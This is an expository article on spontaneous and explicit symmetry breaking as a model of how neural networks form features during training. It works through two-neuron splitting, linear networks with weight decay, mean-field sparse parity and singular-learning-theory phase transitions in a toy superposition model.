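# Spontaneous symmetry breaking as a model of how neural networks form features in training

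## What spontaneous symmetry breaking means, in physics and in a neural network

In physics, spontaneous symmetry breaking occurs when the laws governing a system treat several outcomes alike but the system ends up in one of them. For example, a sharp pencil standing on its tip falls in some direction, though gravity makes no direction more likely than another. Some machine-learning researchers use the idea to explain how a neural network acquires its internal structure during training, and why that structure often appears suddenly. If they are right, the data determine only part of any learned structure, and the rest could equally well have come out differently.

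A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result, such as tanh or ReLU (which is max(0, z)). The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving all the weights a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The stochastic version estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as an edge in an image, usually as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. Training starts from random weights, and features form as the weights change, without anyone designing them by hand.

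### Magnets, crystals and a hat

We can model a piece of iron as many small bar magnets, each of which has lower energy when it lines up with its neighbours. The energy depends only on the angles between neighbours, so turning all the magnets together doesn't change it. When the iron is hot, the magnets point in all directions and the total magnetisation is zero. Below a critical temperature they line up, giving the iron a north pole that points in some direction. Sethna (1992) explains in *Order Parameters, Broken Symmetry, and Topology* that the material and the temperature largely determine the length of the magnetisation but not its direction.

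The magnetisation is an order parameter, a quantity that is zero in the symmetric state and nonzero once the symmetry is broken. *Theories of Matter* (2010) explains that its orientation describes how the symmetry broke and its magnitude describes by how much. In the magnet, the orientation is arbitrary, while the magnitude is determined by the physics.

The standard mathematical picture uses a point φ in a plane and the energy

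V = r|φ|² + λ|φ|⁴, with λ > 0.

V depends only on the distance of φ from the origin, so rotating φ never changes it. For r > 0, both terms rise with distance and the only minimum is at φ = 0. For r < 0, the energy first falls as φ leaves the origin and then rises again further out, so the surface is shaped like a Mexican hat. The lowest points form a ring of radius √(−r/2λ). A ball on this surface comes to rest at one point of the ring, and a rotation carries it to a different point, so the resting state has less symmetry than V. Moving the ball around the ring takes no energy, so physicists call this a flat direction.

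As r falls through zero, the ring expands from radius zero and the order parameter grows continuously, which makes this a second-order transition. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. *An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* (Beekman, Rademaker and van Wezel, 2019) gives the example ½o² + ¼u·o⁴ + ⅙o⁶ for an order parameter o. Side minima appear once u drops below −2, but they stay higher than the minimum at zero until u ≈ −2.3, where the value of o at the lowest minimum jumps from 0 to about 1.3.

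An ordered crystal is less symmetric than a gas, even though it looks more symmetric, because the symmetry in question belongs to the set of possible states. Sethna suggests thinking of a fluid as the collection of all its possible snapshots. Rotating that collection by any angle leaves it unchanged, but rotating a crystal by a random angle points its rows of atoms in a new direction. A gas and a liquid are equally symmetric, yet a gas can condense abruptly, with a jump in density, so an abrupt change alone is not evidence that a symmetry has broken.

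### Symmetries of the weights

In a network, the weights θ take the place of the magnets and the loss takes the place of the energy. A parameter symmetry is a change g to the weights that leaves the output unchanged for every input x, so f(gθ, x) = f(θ, x). Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue many of these in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. A symmetric state is a setting of the weights that the symmetry leaves unchanged. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines it equivalently as a setting equal to its average over all the transformations in the symmetry group.

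In a network with one hidden layer, hidden neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ and outgoing weight uᵢ. The wᵢ stack to form the matrix W₁, and the uᵢ stack to form W₂.

| Symmetry | Change to the weights | Why the output stays the same | Symmetric state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping two neurons | exchange (w₁, u₁) and (w₂, u₂) | the output is a sum, and order does not matter | two identical neurons |
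| Flipping a tanh neuron | (w, u) becomes (−w, −u) | tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) | w = u = 0, a neuron that does nothing |
| Rotating a linear hidden layer | W₁ becomes RW₁, W₂ becomes W₂R⁻¹ | R⁻¹R cancels | the layer makes no use of the dimensions that R turns |

Swaps and flips are discrete, and they multiply quickly. A layer of ten distinct tanh neurons has 10! × 2¹⁰ equivalent settings, about 3.7 billion. Rotations are continuous and produce flat directions, like the ring under the hat. (In a linear layer any invertible matrix can stand in for R. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have the same freedom in their attention layers.)

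A magnet that points north affects a nearby compass differently from one that points east, but two networks that differ only by a swap of neurons compute exactly the same function. Beekman and colleagues distinguish a symmetry, such as turning the pencil relative to the table, from a redescription, such as turning the whole universe. Swapping neurons is closer to a redescription, as far as the output is concerned. Breaking the symmetry still has consequences, because two different neurons can compute functions that two identical ones cannot.

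### Two tanh neurons

The smallest useful example is f(x) = u₁ tanh(w₁·x) + u₂ tanh(w₂·x), trained on squared loss. Write e(x) for the error, output minus target. The gradients for neuron i are

∂L/∂wᵢ = E[e(x) uᵢ tanh′(wᵢ·x) x] and ∂L/∂uᵢ = E[e(x) tanh(wᵢ·x)],

where E is the average over the data. If the neurons start identical, these expressions are identical too, so both neurons take the same step and stay identical for ever. The pair behaves as one neuron. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that random batches do not help, since each batch also gives both neurons the same gradient. Dropout, which switches neurons off at random, does help.

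Now let the neurons differ slightly. Suppose the merged pair has settled at shared weights w and u, where its gradient is zero, and set w₁ = w + δ and w₂ = w − δ. Swapping the neurons turns δ into −δ without changing the loss, so odd powers of δ cannot appear:

L(δ) = L(0) + ½ δᵀSδ + higher orders, with S = E[e(x) · 2u tanh″(w·x) · xxᵀ].

Liu, Wu and Wang (2019), in *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures*, call S the splitting matrix. They studied when it helps to duplicate a neuron deliberately, and proved that if all the eigenvalues of S are positive, no small split lowers the loss. If the smallest eigenvalue is negative, the best small split replaces the neuron with two equal copies that move apart along the corresponding eigenvector. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the part of δ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ changes in proportion to e^(−μt/2),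 so it shrinks if the loss curves upwards in that direction (μ > 0) and grows if the loss curves downwards (μ < 0).

Because tanh is concave for positive inputs, two neurons with slightly different slopes together produce slightly less than two equal ones. If the merged pair overshoots the target there, and nothing elsewhere outweighs this, moving the neurons apart reduces the error, so the curvature is negative. The data therefore determine whether the neurons separate, along which axis and how fast, while the starting difference affects only which neuron goes which way. Here μ corresponds to r in the hat potential, and w₁ − w₂ is the order parameter.

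Exponential growth also explains some of the suddenness. Making the initial difference a thousand times smaller only delays the split, by about 14/|μ| units of time. The loss barely changes until the split, then drops.

Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, shows that the noise from random batches can pull neurons towards the symmetric state instead of pushing them apart. Near that state, each step multiplies δ by a random factor, and at a large learning rate the typical product of these factors can shrink even where the average curvature is negative. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, also pushes towards the symmetric state, because it adds positive curvature in every direction.

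The example so far begins near the symmetric state, but training can also bring a network there. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* for two ReLU neurons trained on Gaussian inputs to copy two fixed "teacher" neurons, whose directions lay at most 90° apart. From small initial weights, both learners first turn towards the direction halfway between the teachers, because they hardly affect each other while their weights are small and each correlates best with the target in that direction. There they approach a saddle, a stationary point from which the loss still falls in some direction. From typical starting points they then leave it, and each learner converges to a different teacher. Apart from the perfect solutions, every stationary point with both neurons active is a saddle, so such a pair has no bad local minimum to get stuck in. The data determine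 the two final directions, and chance determines only which learner copies which teacher. Saad and Solla had described such a plateau in 1995, in a study that *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) summarises, and the 2026 paper adds the proof for ReLU.

### Spontaneous and explicit breaking

If the iron is in an external magnetic field, the magnetisation follows the field, because the field adds a term to the energy that favours one direction, like tilting the hat. This is called explicit symmetry breaking, as opposed to spontaneous. In a network, the data, a regulariser such as weight decay, or the optimiser can break a symmetry explicitly. The weight decay penalty does not change when a linear hidden layer is rotated, but it does change when the layer is stretched, so of all the invertible maps only the rotations remain symmetries.

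Random initialisation is better counted as part of the spontaneous case than as a tilt, even though it makes the neurons unequal at the start of every run. The starting weights are drawn from a distribution that is the same for every neuron, and real magnets also need some stray disturbance to settle their direction. Beekman and colleagues call symmetry breaking spontaneous when an arbitrarily small disturbance is enough to cause it in a sufficiently large system.

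Machine-learning papers often use "symmetry breaking" to mean explicit symmetry breaking. For example, *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) defines it as changing a network's computation so that fewer weight settings represent the same function.

The optimiser is the least obvious source of explicit breaking. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) calls an optimiser rotation-equivariant if rotating the whole problem just rotates the path it takes. Gradient descent has this property, but Adam, a very widely used optimiser, does not, because it divides each coordinate of the step by a running estimate of that coordinate's gradient size. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) argues this from Adam's first step, which uses only the signs of the gradient and so generally runs along a diagonal in two dimensions. If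 we rotate the problem by 45°, take the step and rotate back, the step runs along an axis instead.

The effect is large. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compared runs on the same problem written in different hidden bases. When the bases differed only by swaps and sign flips, Adam's paths matched to within rounding error. For general rotations, the weights differed by up to 91% of their size within 40 steps, and the final fitted matrix changed by about a third. Gradient descent's paths matched in both cases. The two-neuron example therefore still holds under Adam, but the example of the ring of rotated solutions does not, because Adam treats points on the ring unequally. If features trained with Adam tend to line up with individual neurons, the optimiser may be the cause, so the alignment is not necessarily spontaneous.

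Even plain gradient descent fails to respect some symmetries. Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's inputs to a standard spread, so multiplying the weights just before it by a constant c doesn't change the output. But it makes the gradient c times smaller and the weights c times larger, so each training step changes the weights c² times less relative to their size. Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, trained two copies of the image network VGG11 that differed only in this scale. The copies started with the same loss but then followed different loss curves.

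Tanaka and Kunin describe training as mechanics, with the loss as potential energy and the learning rule as kinetic energy. Rotations and shifts leave the kinetic energy of ordinary gradient descent unchanged, but rescaling changes it, which they call kinetic symmetry breaking. They find that this makes the effective learning rate adapt during training, much as an adaptive optimiser would. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) derives a general condition for when a training algorithm's effective potential breaks a continuous symmetry. Under this condition, too, rescaling symmetry is broken and rotational symmetry is not.

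### Earlier and neighbouring uses of the idea

The phrase "spontaneous symmetry breaking" was in use in deep learning theory by March 2017, when *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network* (2017) applied it to ReLU neurons that converge to a saddle from a perfectly symmetric start but to a proper solution if that start is perturbed even slightly. Later that year, Fok, An and Wang (2017), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Deep Neural Networks*, claimed much more broadly that deep networks spontaneously break symmetries of their weights towards the end of training, and that this improves generalisation. They wrote down the hat potential with the learning rate η as temperature, so that r is proportional to −μ² + ¼λη² and changes sign once η drops below a critical value. But they got this shape by assuming a rotational symmetry and cutting off the expansion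 at fourth order, and they did not compute the potential's constants from a dataset. Their symmetry also differs from a parameter symmetry because it rotates a layer's inputs along with its weights. The proposal is suggestive, but the two-neuron calculations are much better supported.

In *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation*, Iqbal, Keller and colleagues (2026) use the same potential to study how a signal travels through a deep network. They build layers that commute with a rotation and follow the signal from layer to layer, so depth plays the role of time. When the random weights are small, the signal dies out. Above a threshold weight size, it survives and carries an angle through the network. Networks of 100 such layers became trainable at about that threshold. The symmetry is built in and acts on activations, and the threshold exists before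 training starts, so these results do not bear on how training forms features.

### Finite networks and symmetric posteriors

Strictly speaking, physical symmetries break spontaneously only in infinitely large systems. An exercise by Beekman and colleagues shows why. The average magnetisation of a classical magnet over all its states, weighted by their thermal probability, is zero at every temperature, because each state has an equally probable partner pointing the opposite way. To get a nonzero magnetisation, physicists add a weak field, let the size go to infinity and only then remove the field. In practice, systems effectively reach this limit at somewhere between 100 and 10,000 particles, according to *Criteria for the absence of quantum fluctuations after spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2014).

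How much a network's finite size weakens the analogy depends on the claim. Two tanh neurons still separate under noiseless gradient descent, which has nothing that would bring them back together. But a finite network has no guarantee that the outcome is permanent once there is noise, or that a threshold stays perfectly sharp. "Phase transition" is therefore a looser term in training than in physics.

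The other limit concerns Bayesian accounts of learning, which replace the single trained network with a posterior. The posterior gives every setting of the weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times how well it explains the data. If neither factor changes when two neurons swap, the posterior cannot change either. It gives (w₁, w₂) and (w₂, w₁) equal probability for any dataset, so the average of w₁ − w₂ is exactly zero. The symmetry can be broken only in a single training run or in one region of the posterior. But the squared distance |w₁ − w₂|² is the same for both orderings, so its average can grow as data accumulate. We can use it to detect that the neurons have become different, but not to tell which is which.

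## Solvable networks in which features appear one after another

A network without nonlinearities can only compute a linear function of its input, which ordinary linear regression would find in one step. But gradient descent on such a network still learns features one at a time, with plateaus in between, and we can work out each stage on paper. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) does this for linear networks of any depth by varying the strength of the weight decay.

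### One hidden layer

The network computes W₂W₁x, and its loss is the mean squared error plus β times the sum of the squared weights. A feature here is a pattern in the data that pairs a direction in the input with a direction in the output that it helps to predict. The strength of the pattern is the covariance η between the two. To represent a pattern, the first layer maps the input direction onto some unit vector v in the hidden layer, and the second layer maps v onto the output direction. Each layer scales by σ, so the whole network scales the pattern by σ².

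Apart from a constant, the squared error contributes κσ⁴ − 2ησ², where κ is the variance of the input along the pattern. Weight decay contributes βσ² for each layer. Together they give

L(σ) = κσ⁴ − 2(η − β)σ².

This is the hat potential again, with r = −2(η − β) and σ as the order parameter. If β > η, the only minimum is at σ = 0 and the network doesn't learn the pattern. If β < η, the minimum is at σ² = (η − β)/κ. Each pattern has its own independent copy of this loss.

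Ladewig and colleagues use κ = 1 and three patterns, with η = 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3. The table gives the minima at two values of β and the time when each feature emerges in a training run (explained below).

| Pattern strength η | Learned only if β is below | σ² at β = 0.5 | σ² at β = 0.1 | Time to reach half of final σ² at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 4.0 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 7.2 |
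| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 15.3 |

At β = 0.5 the network has learned two features, though the second only weakly. The third appears when β falls to 0.3. Each σ grows from zero as √(η − β), so these are second-order transitions. They are sharp even in a tiny network because there is no noise to blur them.

### Why deeper networks jump

With two hidden layers the signal passes through three weight matrices, so the pattern has strength σ³ and the loss (for κ = 1) becomes

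L(σ) = σ⁶ − 2ησ³ + 3βσ².

When σ is small, σ³ is much smaller than σ², so weight decay dominates near zero. This keeps σ = 0 a local minimum for any β > 0, however strong the pattern is. A second minimum can only appear some distance from zero, which makes the transition first-order.

For η = 0.95, the second minimum appears when β drops below about 0.44 and becomes the lower of the two at about 0.37. At that point the best value of σ jumps from 0 to 0.78, and the strength σ³ jumps from zero to half of η. A real training run may not jump there. Gradient descent without noise stays in its current minimum, so a network that starts with small weights can remain stuck at zero long after a better solution exists. With noise the network can escape, but Ladewig and colleagues expect this to be rare because the network has to cross a barrier.

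### A single training run

So far σ has changed because β changed. In ordinary training nobody turns such a knob, so the more relevant case is a fixed β and a network that starts with small weights. For one hidden layer and κ = 1, the paper's equation for gradient descent with very small steps is

dσ/dt = 2(η − β)σ − 2σ³.

While σ is small, the cubic term hardly matters and σ grows exponentially at rate 2(η − β). Later the cubic term stops the growth. Solving the equation with β = 0.1 and a starting value of σ = 0.001 for all three patterns gives times of roughly 4, 7 and 15 units, shown in the last column of the table.

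At t = 5 the first feature has reached 97% of its final strength, while the second is still below 2% of its own. The loss falls by 0.72, then 0.20, then 0.04, with plateaus between the drops. As with the two tanh neurons, starting from smaller weights lengthens the plateaus but not the drops.

During each plateau, the network is near a saddle. At the first plateau, it has the best solution that uses a single pattern, but the loss still falls in the direction of the second pattern. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and it is a dynamical transition in the sense that the network moves from one critical point to the next. Ladewig and colleagues describe their weight-decay transitions as a static version of the same process. In deeper networks, weight decay turns the saddles along this route into minima where training can stop.

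When β is lowered in a network with one hidden layer, the data alone determine the order in which patterns emerge, because the thresholds depend only on η. In a training run, the order also depends on the starting weights. If the second pattern's σ started about 18 times larger than the first's, both patterns would emerge at the same time. The stronger pattern reliably emerges first only if the starting values of σ are similar or all extremely small.

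Features take much longer to emerge in deeper networks. With two hidden layers and no weight decay, σ initially grows at a rate proportional to σ², which is far slower than exponential growth when σ is tiny. Starting from σ = 0.001, the three features would take about 530, 910 and 1,670 time units to emerge. With weight decay of β = 0.1, they would never emerge, because even the strongest pattern shrinks to zero unless its σ starts above about 0.105.

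### What is learned and where it is stored

The loss does not depend on the vector v. The data determine which input direction the network connects to which output direction, and how strongly, but the connection can run through any direction in the hidden layer. Before the network learns anything, all its weights are close to zero and every hidden direction is equivalent. Learning a feature picks one of these directions, which spontaneously breaks the symmetry between them.

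In a hidden layer with three neurons, the first feature can lie along any direction in three-dimensional space, so its possible positions form a sphere. The second has to be perpendicular to the first, which leaves a circle. The third has only a choice of sign. The dimensions of these sets add up to 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 flat directions, the same number that Ladewig and colleagues find from the curvature of the loss.

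The starting weights make the choice. Early in training, the first layer's response to the input direction and the second layer's sensitivity to the output direction are two small random vectors in the hidden space. Their sum grows exponentially and their difference dies away, so the strongest feature ends up along the sum. If the starting weights are Gaussian, every direction is equally likely. (This holds for gradient descent. Adam treats the directions unequally, as the previous section explained.)

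Ladewig and colleagues left the symmetry-breaking interpretation of their transitions to follow-up work. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026) supply it in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, and they separate explicit from spontaneous breaking in much the same way. If the task involves only the strongest pattern, the network can respond to the second pattern with any strength without raising the loss. Adding the second pattern to the task changes the loss function and removes this freedom, so the breaking is explicit. In their smallest model, each pattern has one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, and the minima are at a = b = √(η − β) and a = b = −√(η − β). The product ab is the same at both minima, and training picks one of the two signs spontaneously.

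Weight decay can make the loss curve upwards even in directions that the data do not determine, so curvature alone does not show which directions are arbitrary. Take one pattern with η = 0.95, a hidden layer of two neurons and β = 0.1, with four weights in all. At a minimum, the loss has a curvature of 3.4 in the direction that changes the strength of the pattern and zero in the direction that rotates v. The other two directions put the layers out of balance without changing the output to first order. The curvature in these directions is 0.4, all of it from weight decay.

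Ersoy and colleagues distinguish these cases using the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the weights alters the model's predicted distribution of outputs. The Fisher information is positive only for the direction that changes the strength of the pattern. The loss penalises the two unbalanced directions, but no amount of data could distinguish networks that differ only along them.

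### From linear to nonlinear networks

The exact results assume that the input's directions of variation line up with the patterns and that data are unlimited. Otherwise, the learned directions rotate as β changes, and the thresholds vary from one dataset to another. Ladewig and colleagues also trained a nonlinear (tanh) network on Gaussian data. Features appeared at about the same values of β as in the linear case, but this is a weak test because a linear function is the best answer for such data. Their sigmoid network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, is a stronger test. As β fell to about 0.02, the number of directions that the network's weight matrices effectively used rose in jumps. Below that value, the linear description failed.

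Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, start from a nonlinear problem instead. Their main test is sparse parity, in which each input is 35 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of four of them. Knowing only some of these four doesn't help predict the output, so the network has to find all four. They train a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons by gradient descent with weight decay and added Gaussian noise. Run for long enough, this procedure draws samples from a Bayesian posterior.

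Their order parameter m_S is the average of the network's output times the correct output. It is 0 if the network has learned nothing about the parity and 1 if it has learned it fully. An exact calculation is out of reach because each neuron's best weights depend on those of every other neuron. Mean-field theory, a standard approximation from physics, replaces the other neurons by their average effect. Each neuron then responds only to the error left by the average network, and the average over neurons has to reproduce the network that was assumed at the start. With the scaling used in the experiments, this requirement becomes

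m_S = (1 − m_S) · ⟨ J(w)² / (ν² + Σ(w)/N) ⟩.

J(w) is the correlation between the correct output and a neuron with incoming weights w, and Σ(w) is that neuron's mean squared activation. The noise strength is ν, and the number of neurons is N. The brackets denote an average over the distribution of w. If that average is A, then m_S = A/(1 + A), so A = 0.01 gives almost no learning and A = 9 gives m_S = 0.9.

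The distribution of w depends on m_S, which makes a threshold possible. Weight decay and noise favour small weights with no preferred direction, for which J is tiny, while the data favour weights that correlate with the target. Once the effect of the data is strong enough, weights on the four relevant inputs grow, which increases J and strengthens the effect further. This growth eventually stops because the factor 1 − m_S, the part of the target still to be learned, shrinks.

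The trained networks did show such a threshold at low noise, where m_S stayed near zero up to a critical dataset size between 100 and 1,000 examples and then rose abruptly. The theory roughly predicts this onset. It also gives a formula for the critical noise with unlimited data, which yields ν ≈ 0.03 for a network of this size. The noise in the runs just described was 0.005. When Göring and colleagues let the width go to infinity under the same scaling, the weights stay at their prior distribution and m_S rises smoothly. In physics, by contrast, a sharp transition needs an infinite system.

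### What the theory misses after the onset

Beyond the critical dataset size, the test error of the trained networks fell quickly, while mean-field theory predicted a slow decline. The results differed from the prediction because only 9 of the 512 neurons had become strongly correlated with the target, with large weights on the four relevant inputs, and the rest had barely specialised. In mean-field theory, all the neurons shift slightly in the same average way.

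Göring and colleagues attribute the difference to a feedback loop. A neuron that happens to start slightly better aligned receives larger updates, which align it further. This reduces the error that all neurons are trained on, so the others receive a weaker signal and weight decay dominates their updates.

The modified theory includes this without tracking all the interactions. It gives each input its own penalty on the weights attached to it, roughly inversely proportional to the mean squared weight on that input. The penalty on relevant inputs therefore weakens as the network uses them more. The theory closely matches the measured test error across dataset sizes and noise levels, including a range in which moderate noise reduces the number of examples needed.

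It also changes how the critical value of ν² scales. For a parity of k inputs out of d, this value is proportional to 1/√(dk) in the plain theory but to 1/√k in the modified one, so irrelevant inputs no longer make the task harder in this respect. However, the proof assumes that a small difference between relevant and irrelevant weights already exists.

The good fit is evidence that selecting inputs matters, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed feedback between neurons. The real network has the same weight decay on every input, and the adaptive penalty only imitates the effect of neurons competing. The theory also describes the final distribution rather than the course of training. The tests cover only targets that depend on a few inputs, which suit this kind of penalty.

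### Is the parity transition spontaneous?

Göring and colleagues call the onset a symmetry-breaking phase transition, but they also compare the data term to an external field, which would make the breaking explicit. This comparison is only partly right. In a magnet, a field pushes on the magnetisation even when the magnetisation is zero, which smooths out the transition. Here the data term is proportional to a neuron's outgoing weight times J(w), so it vanishes to first order when the weights are zero. Like η in the linear network, it lowers the curvature along certain directions until the symmetric state becomes unstable, which is why there can still be a threshold.

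But the data determine which directions those are. The weights initially do not favour any of the 35 inputs, and training singles out the four that appear in the target. For the simplified case with unlimited data, Göring and colleagues also prove that m_S has exactly one nonzero solution below the critical noise, whereas a magnet without a field has at least two equivalent ones. The symmetry breaking that m_S measures is therefore explicit, even though it sets in at a threshold. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) more cautiously call the specialisation of neurons a "symmetry-breaking-like crossover" and note that whether it is sharp depends on the model.

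m_S does not capture the spontaneous part of the symmetry breaking, because it stays the same when neurons swap places. Nothing in the data favours the nine neurons that specialised over the other 503. Each neuron can also specialise in several ways. Flipping the signs of two of the four relevant inputs leaves their product unchanged, so a neuron with equal weights on all four and one with two of those weights reversed correlate equally well with the target. The network needs neurons with several of these sign patterns to compute the parity, but chance determines which neuron gets which pattern.

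In nonlinear networks, then, the arbitrary choice is usually which neuron holds a feature, rather than which direction in the whole hidden space represents it. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* starts from the observation that separate training runs often produce nearly the same set of features in a layer, but assign them to different neurons. It proposes measuring how arbitrary the assignment is by forcing the features onto different neurons and seeing how much larger the weights have to be. In an ordinary layer, swapping two neurons doesn't require larger weights. If the architecture treats neurons differently, some assignments need much larger weights than others, and training tends to arrive at the same assignment each time.

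## Superposition and singular learning theory: which transitions break a symmetry

A linear network with two hidden dimensions can learn at most two of the patterns in its data, because each pattern needs a hidden direction perpendicular to the others. A network with a ReLU at its output can store more features than it has hidden dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The smallest such networks are simple enough that we can check whether each transition breaks a symmetry.

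### More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a network that compresses an input x into a shorter vector h = Wx and reconstructs the input as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each entry of x stands for one feature. Column Wᵢ of W is the direction that represents feature i, and if its length is zero, the network does not represent that feature. In the data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss weights the squared error in each feature by that feature's importance.

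One set of networks had 20 features of decreasing importance and five hidden dimensions. When every feature was always active, a network stored the five most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest, just as a linear network would. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, in overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, initially in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Overlap adds error, because an active feature also slightly activates the outputs of its neighbours. But sparse features are rarely active together, and a negative bias followed by a ReLU removes small unwanted activations.

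Elhage and colleagues described phase changes in this model and drew a phase diagram for superposition. The diagram shows how the best solution changes with the data, much as the best linear network changes with the weight decay β. They also saw a single network's loss jump between levels during training, and later work focused on these jumps.

### Six features in a plane

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) analyses a network with six equally important features and two hidden dimensions. They took sparsity to its limit, so that each example contains exactly one active feature, chosen at random, with a random value between 0 and 1. The network has 18 parameters (twelve weights in W and six biases), and they derived an exact formula for its loss.

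Two kinds of change leave this loss the same. Rotating or reflecting the plane cancels out in WᵀW, so the output stays the same for every input, as in a linear hidden layer. Relabelling the features, which permutes the columns of W together with their biases, changes the output. For example, a network that partly confuses features 1 and 2 might become one that partly confuses 1 and 3. The loss stays the same only because permuting the six features leaves the data distribution unchanged. Relabelling is therefore a symmetry of the loss but not a parameter symmetry, and an arbitrary choice between relabelled solutions affects what the network computes.

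Chen and colleagues proved that many of the critical points of this loss are regular polygons. In a k-gon, k of the columns have equal length and point to the corners of a regular polygon, while the remaining columns are zero. In the 5-gon, the five nonzero columns have length 1.17 and their biases are −0.28. The sixth feature has a zero column and a negative bias, so the network always outputs zero for it. In the 6-gon, all six columns have length 1.32 and the biases are −0.62.

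By the exact formula, storing the sixth feature lowers the total loss from 0.0687 in the 5-gon to 0.0482 in the 6-gon. In the 5-gon, each of the five stored features contributes 0.0026 to the loss and the missing one contributes 0.0556. In the 6-gon, every feature contributes 0.0080. The 6-gon's corners are closer together, which triples the error on the first five features, but the error on the sixth falls by a factor of seven.

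### The free energy formula

Singular learning theory, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes how the Bayesian posterior shifts between such solutions as the number of training examples n grows. To find the probability of a region of weight space, we add up the prior times e^(−nL) over all the weights in it. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of this total, so a region with lower free energy has more probability. For the region around a critical point with loss L,

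F ≈ nL + λ log n + c.

The first term measures how badly the solution fits the data, and c stands for terms that barely depend on n. The number λ is the local learning coefficient. The λ log n term comes from how quickly the loss rises around the solution. If it rises quadratically in some direction, only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum keep much probability, and the range of those weights shrinks as 1/√n. Each such direction adds ½ log n to the free energy and a flat direction adds nothing, so in simple cases λ is half the number of directions that are not flat. Finding λ at more complicated critical points requires algebraic geometry.

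We can check this by counting flat directions. The 6-gon has 18 parameters and one flat direction, the rotation, which leaves 17 directions that aren't flat, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. The 5-gon has three more flat directions, one from the missing feature's bias, which can take any negative value, and two from that feature's weight column, which can be any vector short enough not to activate an output. That leaves 14 directions, so λ = 7. Both values match those Chen and colleagues derive.

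The 5-gon has the higher loss (0.06874 against 0.04819) but the lower λ. With few examples its lower λ gives it more probability, and with many examples the 6-gon's lower loss matters more. The two free energies are equal when

−0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535 = 0,

which gives n ≈ 601. The last constant comes from the prior, a standard Gaussian, which penalises the 6-gon for its larger weights. Without this constant, the answer would be about 445.

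Chen and colleagues tested the prediction by drawing samples from the posterior for ten random datasets at each value of n. They classified each sample by the number of corners of its polygon and the number of positive biases. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between n = 600 and n = 700. The classification was unreliable below 400 examples.

The close agreement is encouraging, but it depends on some loose assumptions. Chen and colleagues note that the constant terms are not well understood, and they include only the prior's contribution to them. The likelihood they write down also has half the squared error, whereas the L in their prediction is the full squared error. With the half included, the same calculation gives about 1,300, so the prediction agrees closely only if the sampler used the full squared error. The predicted change is also not very sharp, with the odds moving from 10 to 1 in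 favour of the 5-gon to 10 to 1 against it over about 250 examples.

### Which steps break a symmetry

Chen and colleagues did not compare the symmetry groups of their solutions, but we can do so directly. The most symmetric state has W = 0 and six equal biases. Every rotation, every reflection and all 720 relabellings leave it unchanged. The best bias there is 1/12, the average value of a feature, and for small W the exact formula becomes

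L ≈ 0.2917 + |ΣWᵢ|²/72 − Σ|Wᵢ|²/9.

The last term is always larger than the middle one, so the loss falls whichever way the columns grow. As in the hat potential with r < 0, the symmetric state is unstable. The loss falls fastest when the columns sum to zero, so training tends to spread the columns around the plane. But the data do not determine which way the arrangement points or which feature takes which position in it. Leaving W = 0 therefore spontaneously breaks both the rotation and the relabelling symmetry.

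The polygons keep some of the symmetry. Rotating a hexagon by 60° leaves it unchanged if we also relabel the features to match. The hexagon's six rotations and six reflections form a group of order 12, while the pentagon's group has order 10. Neither group can contain the other, because a subgroup's order must divide the order of the whole group, and 10 does not divide 12. The step from pentagon to hexagon therefore rearranges the features and is not a simple loss of symmetry, which would require the pentagon's group to contain the hexagon's.

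The table includes two other solutions that matter in training. A plus sign means that one missing feature has a bias of +1/12, so the network always outputs that feature's average value instead of zero.

| Solution | Loss | λ | Order of symmetry group | Different functions with this loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺-gon | 0.1042 | about 5 (estimated) | 8 | 90 |
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 7 | 10 | 72 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 10 | 72 |
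| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 12 | 60 |

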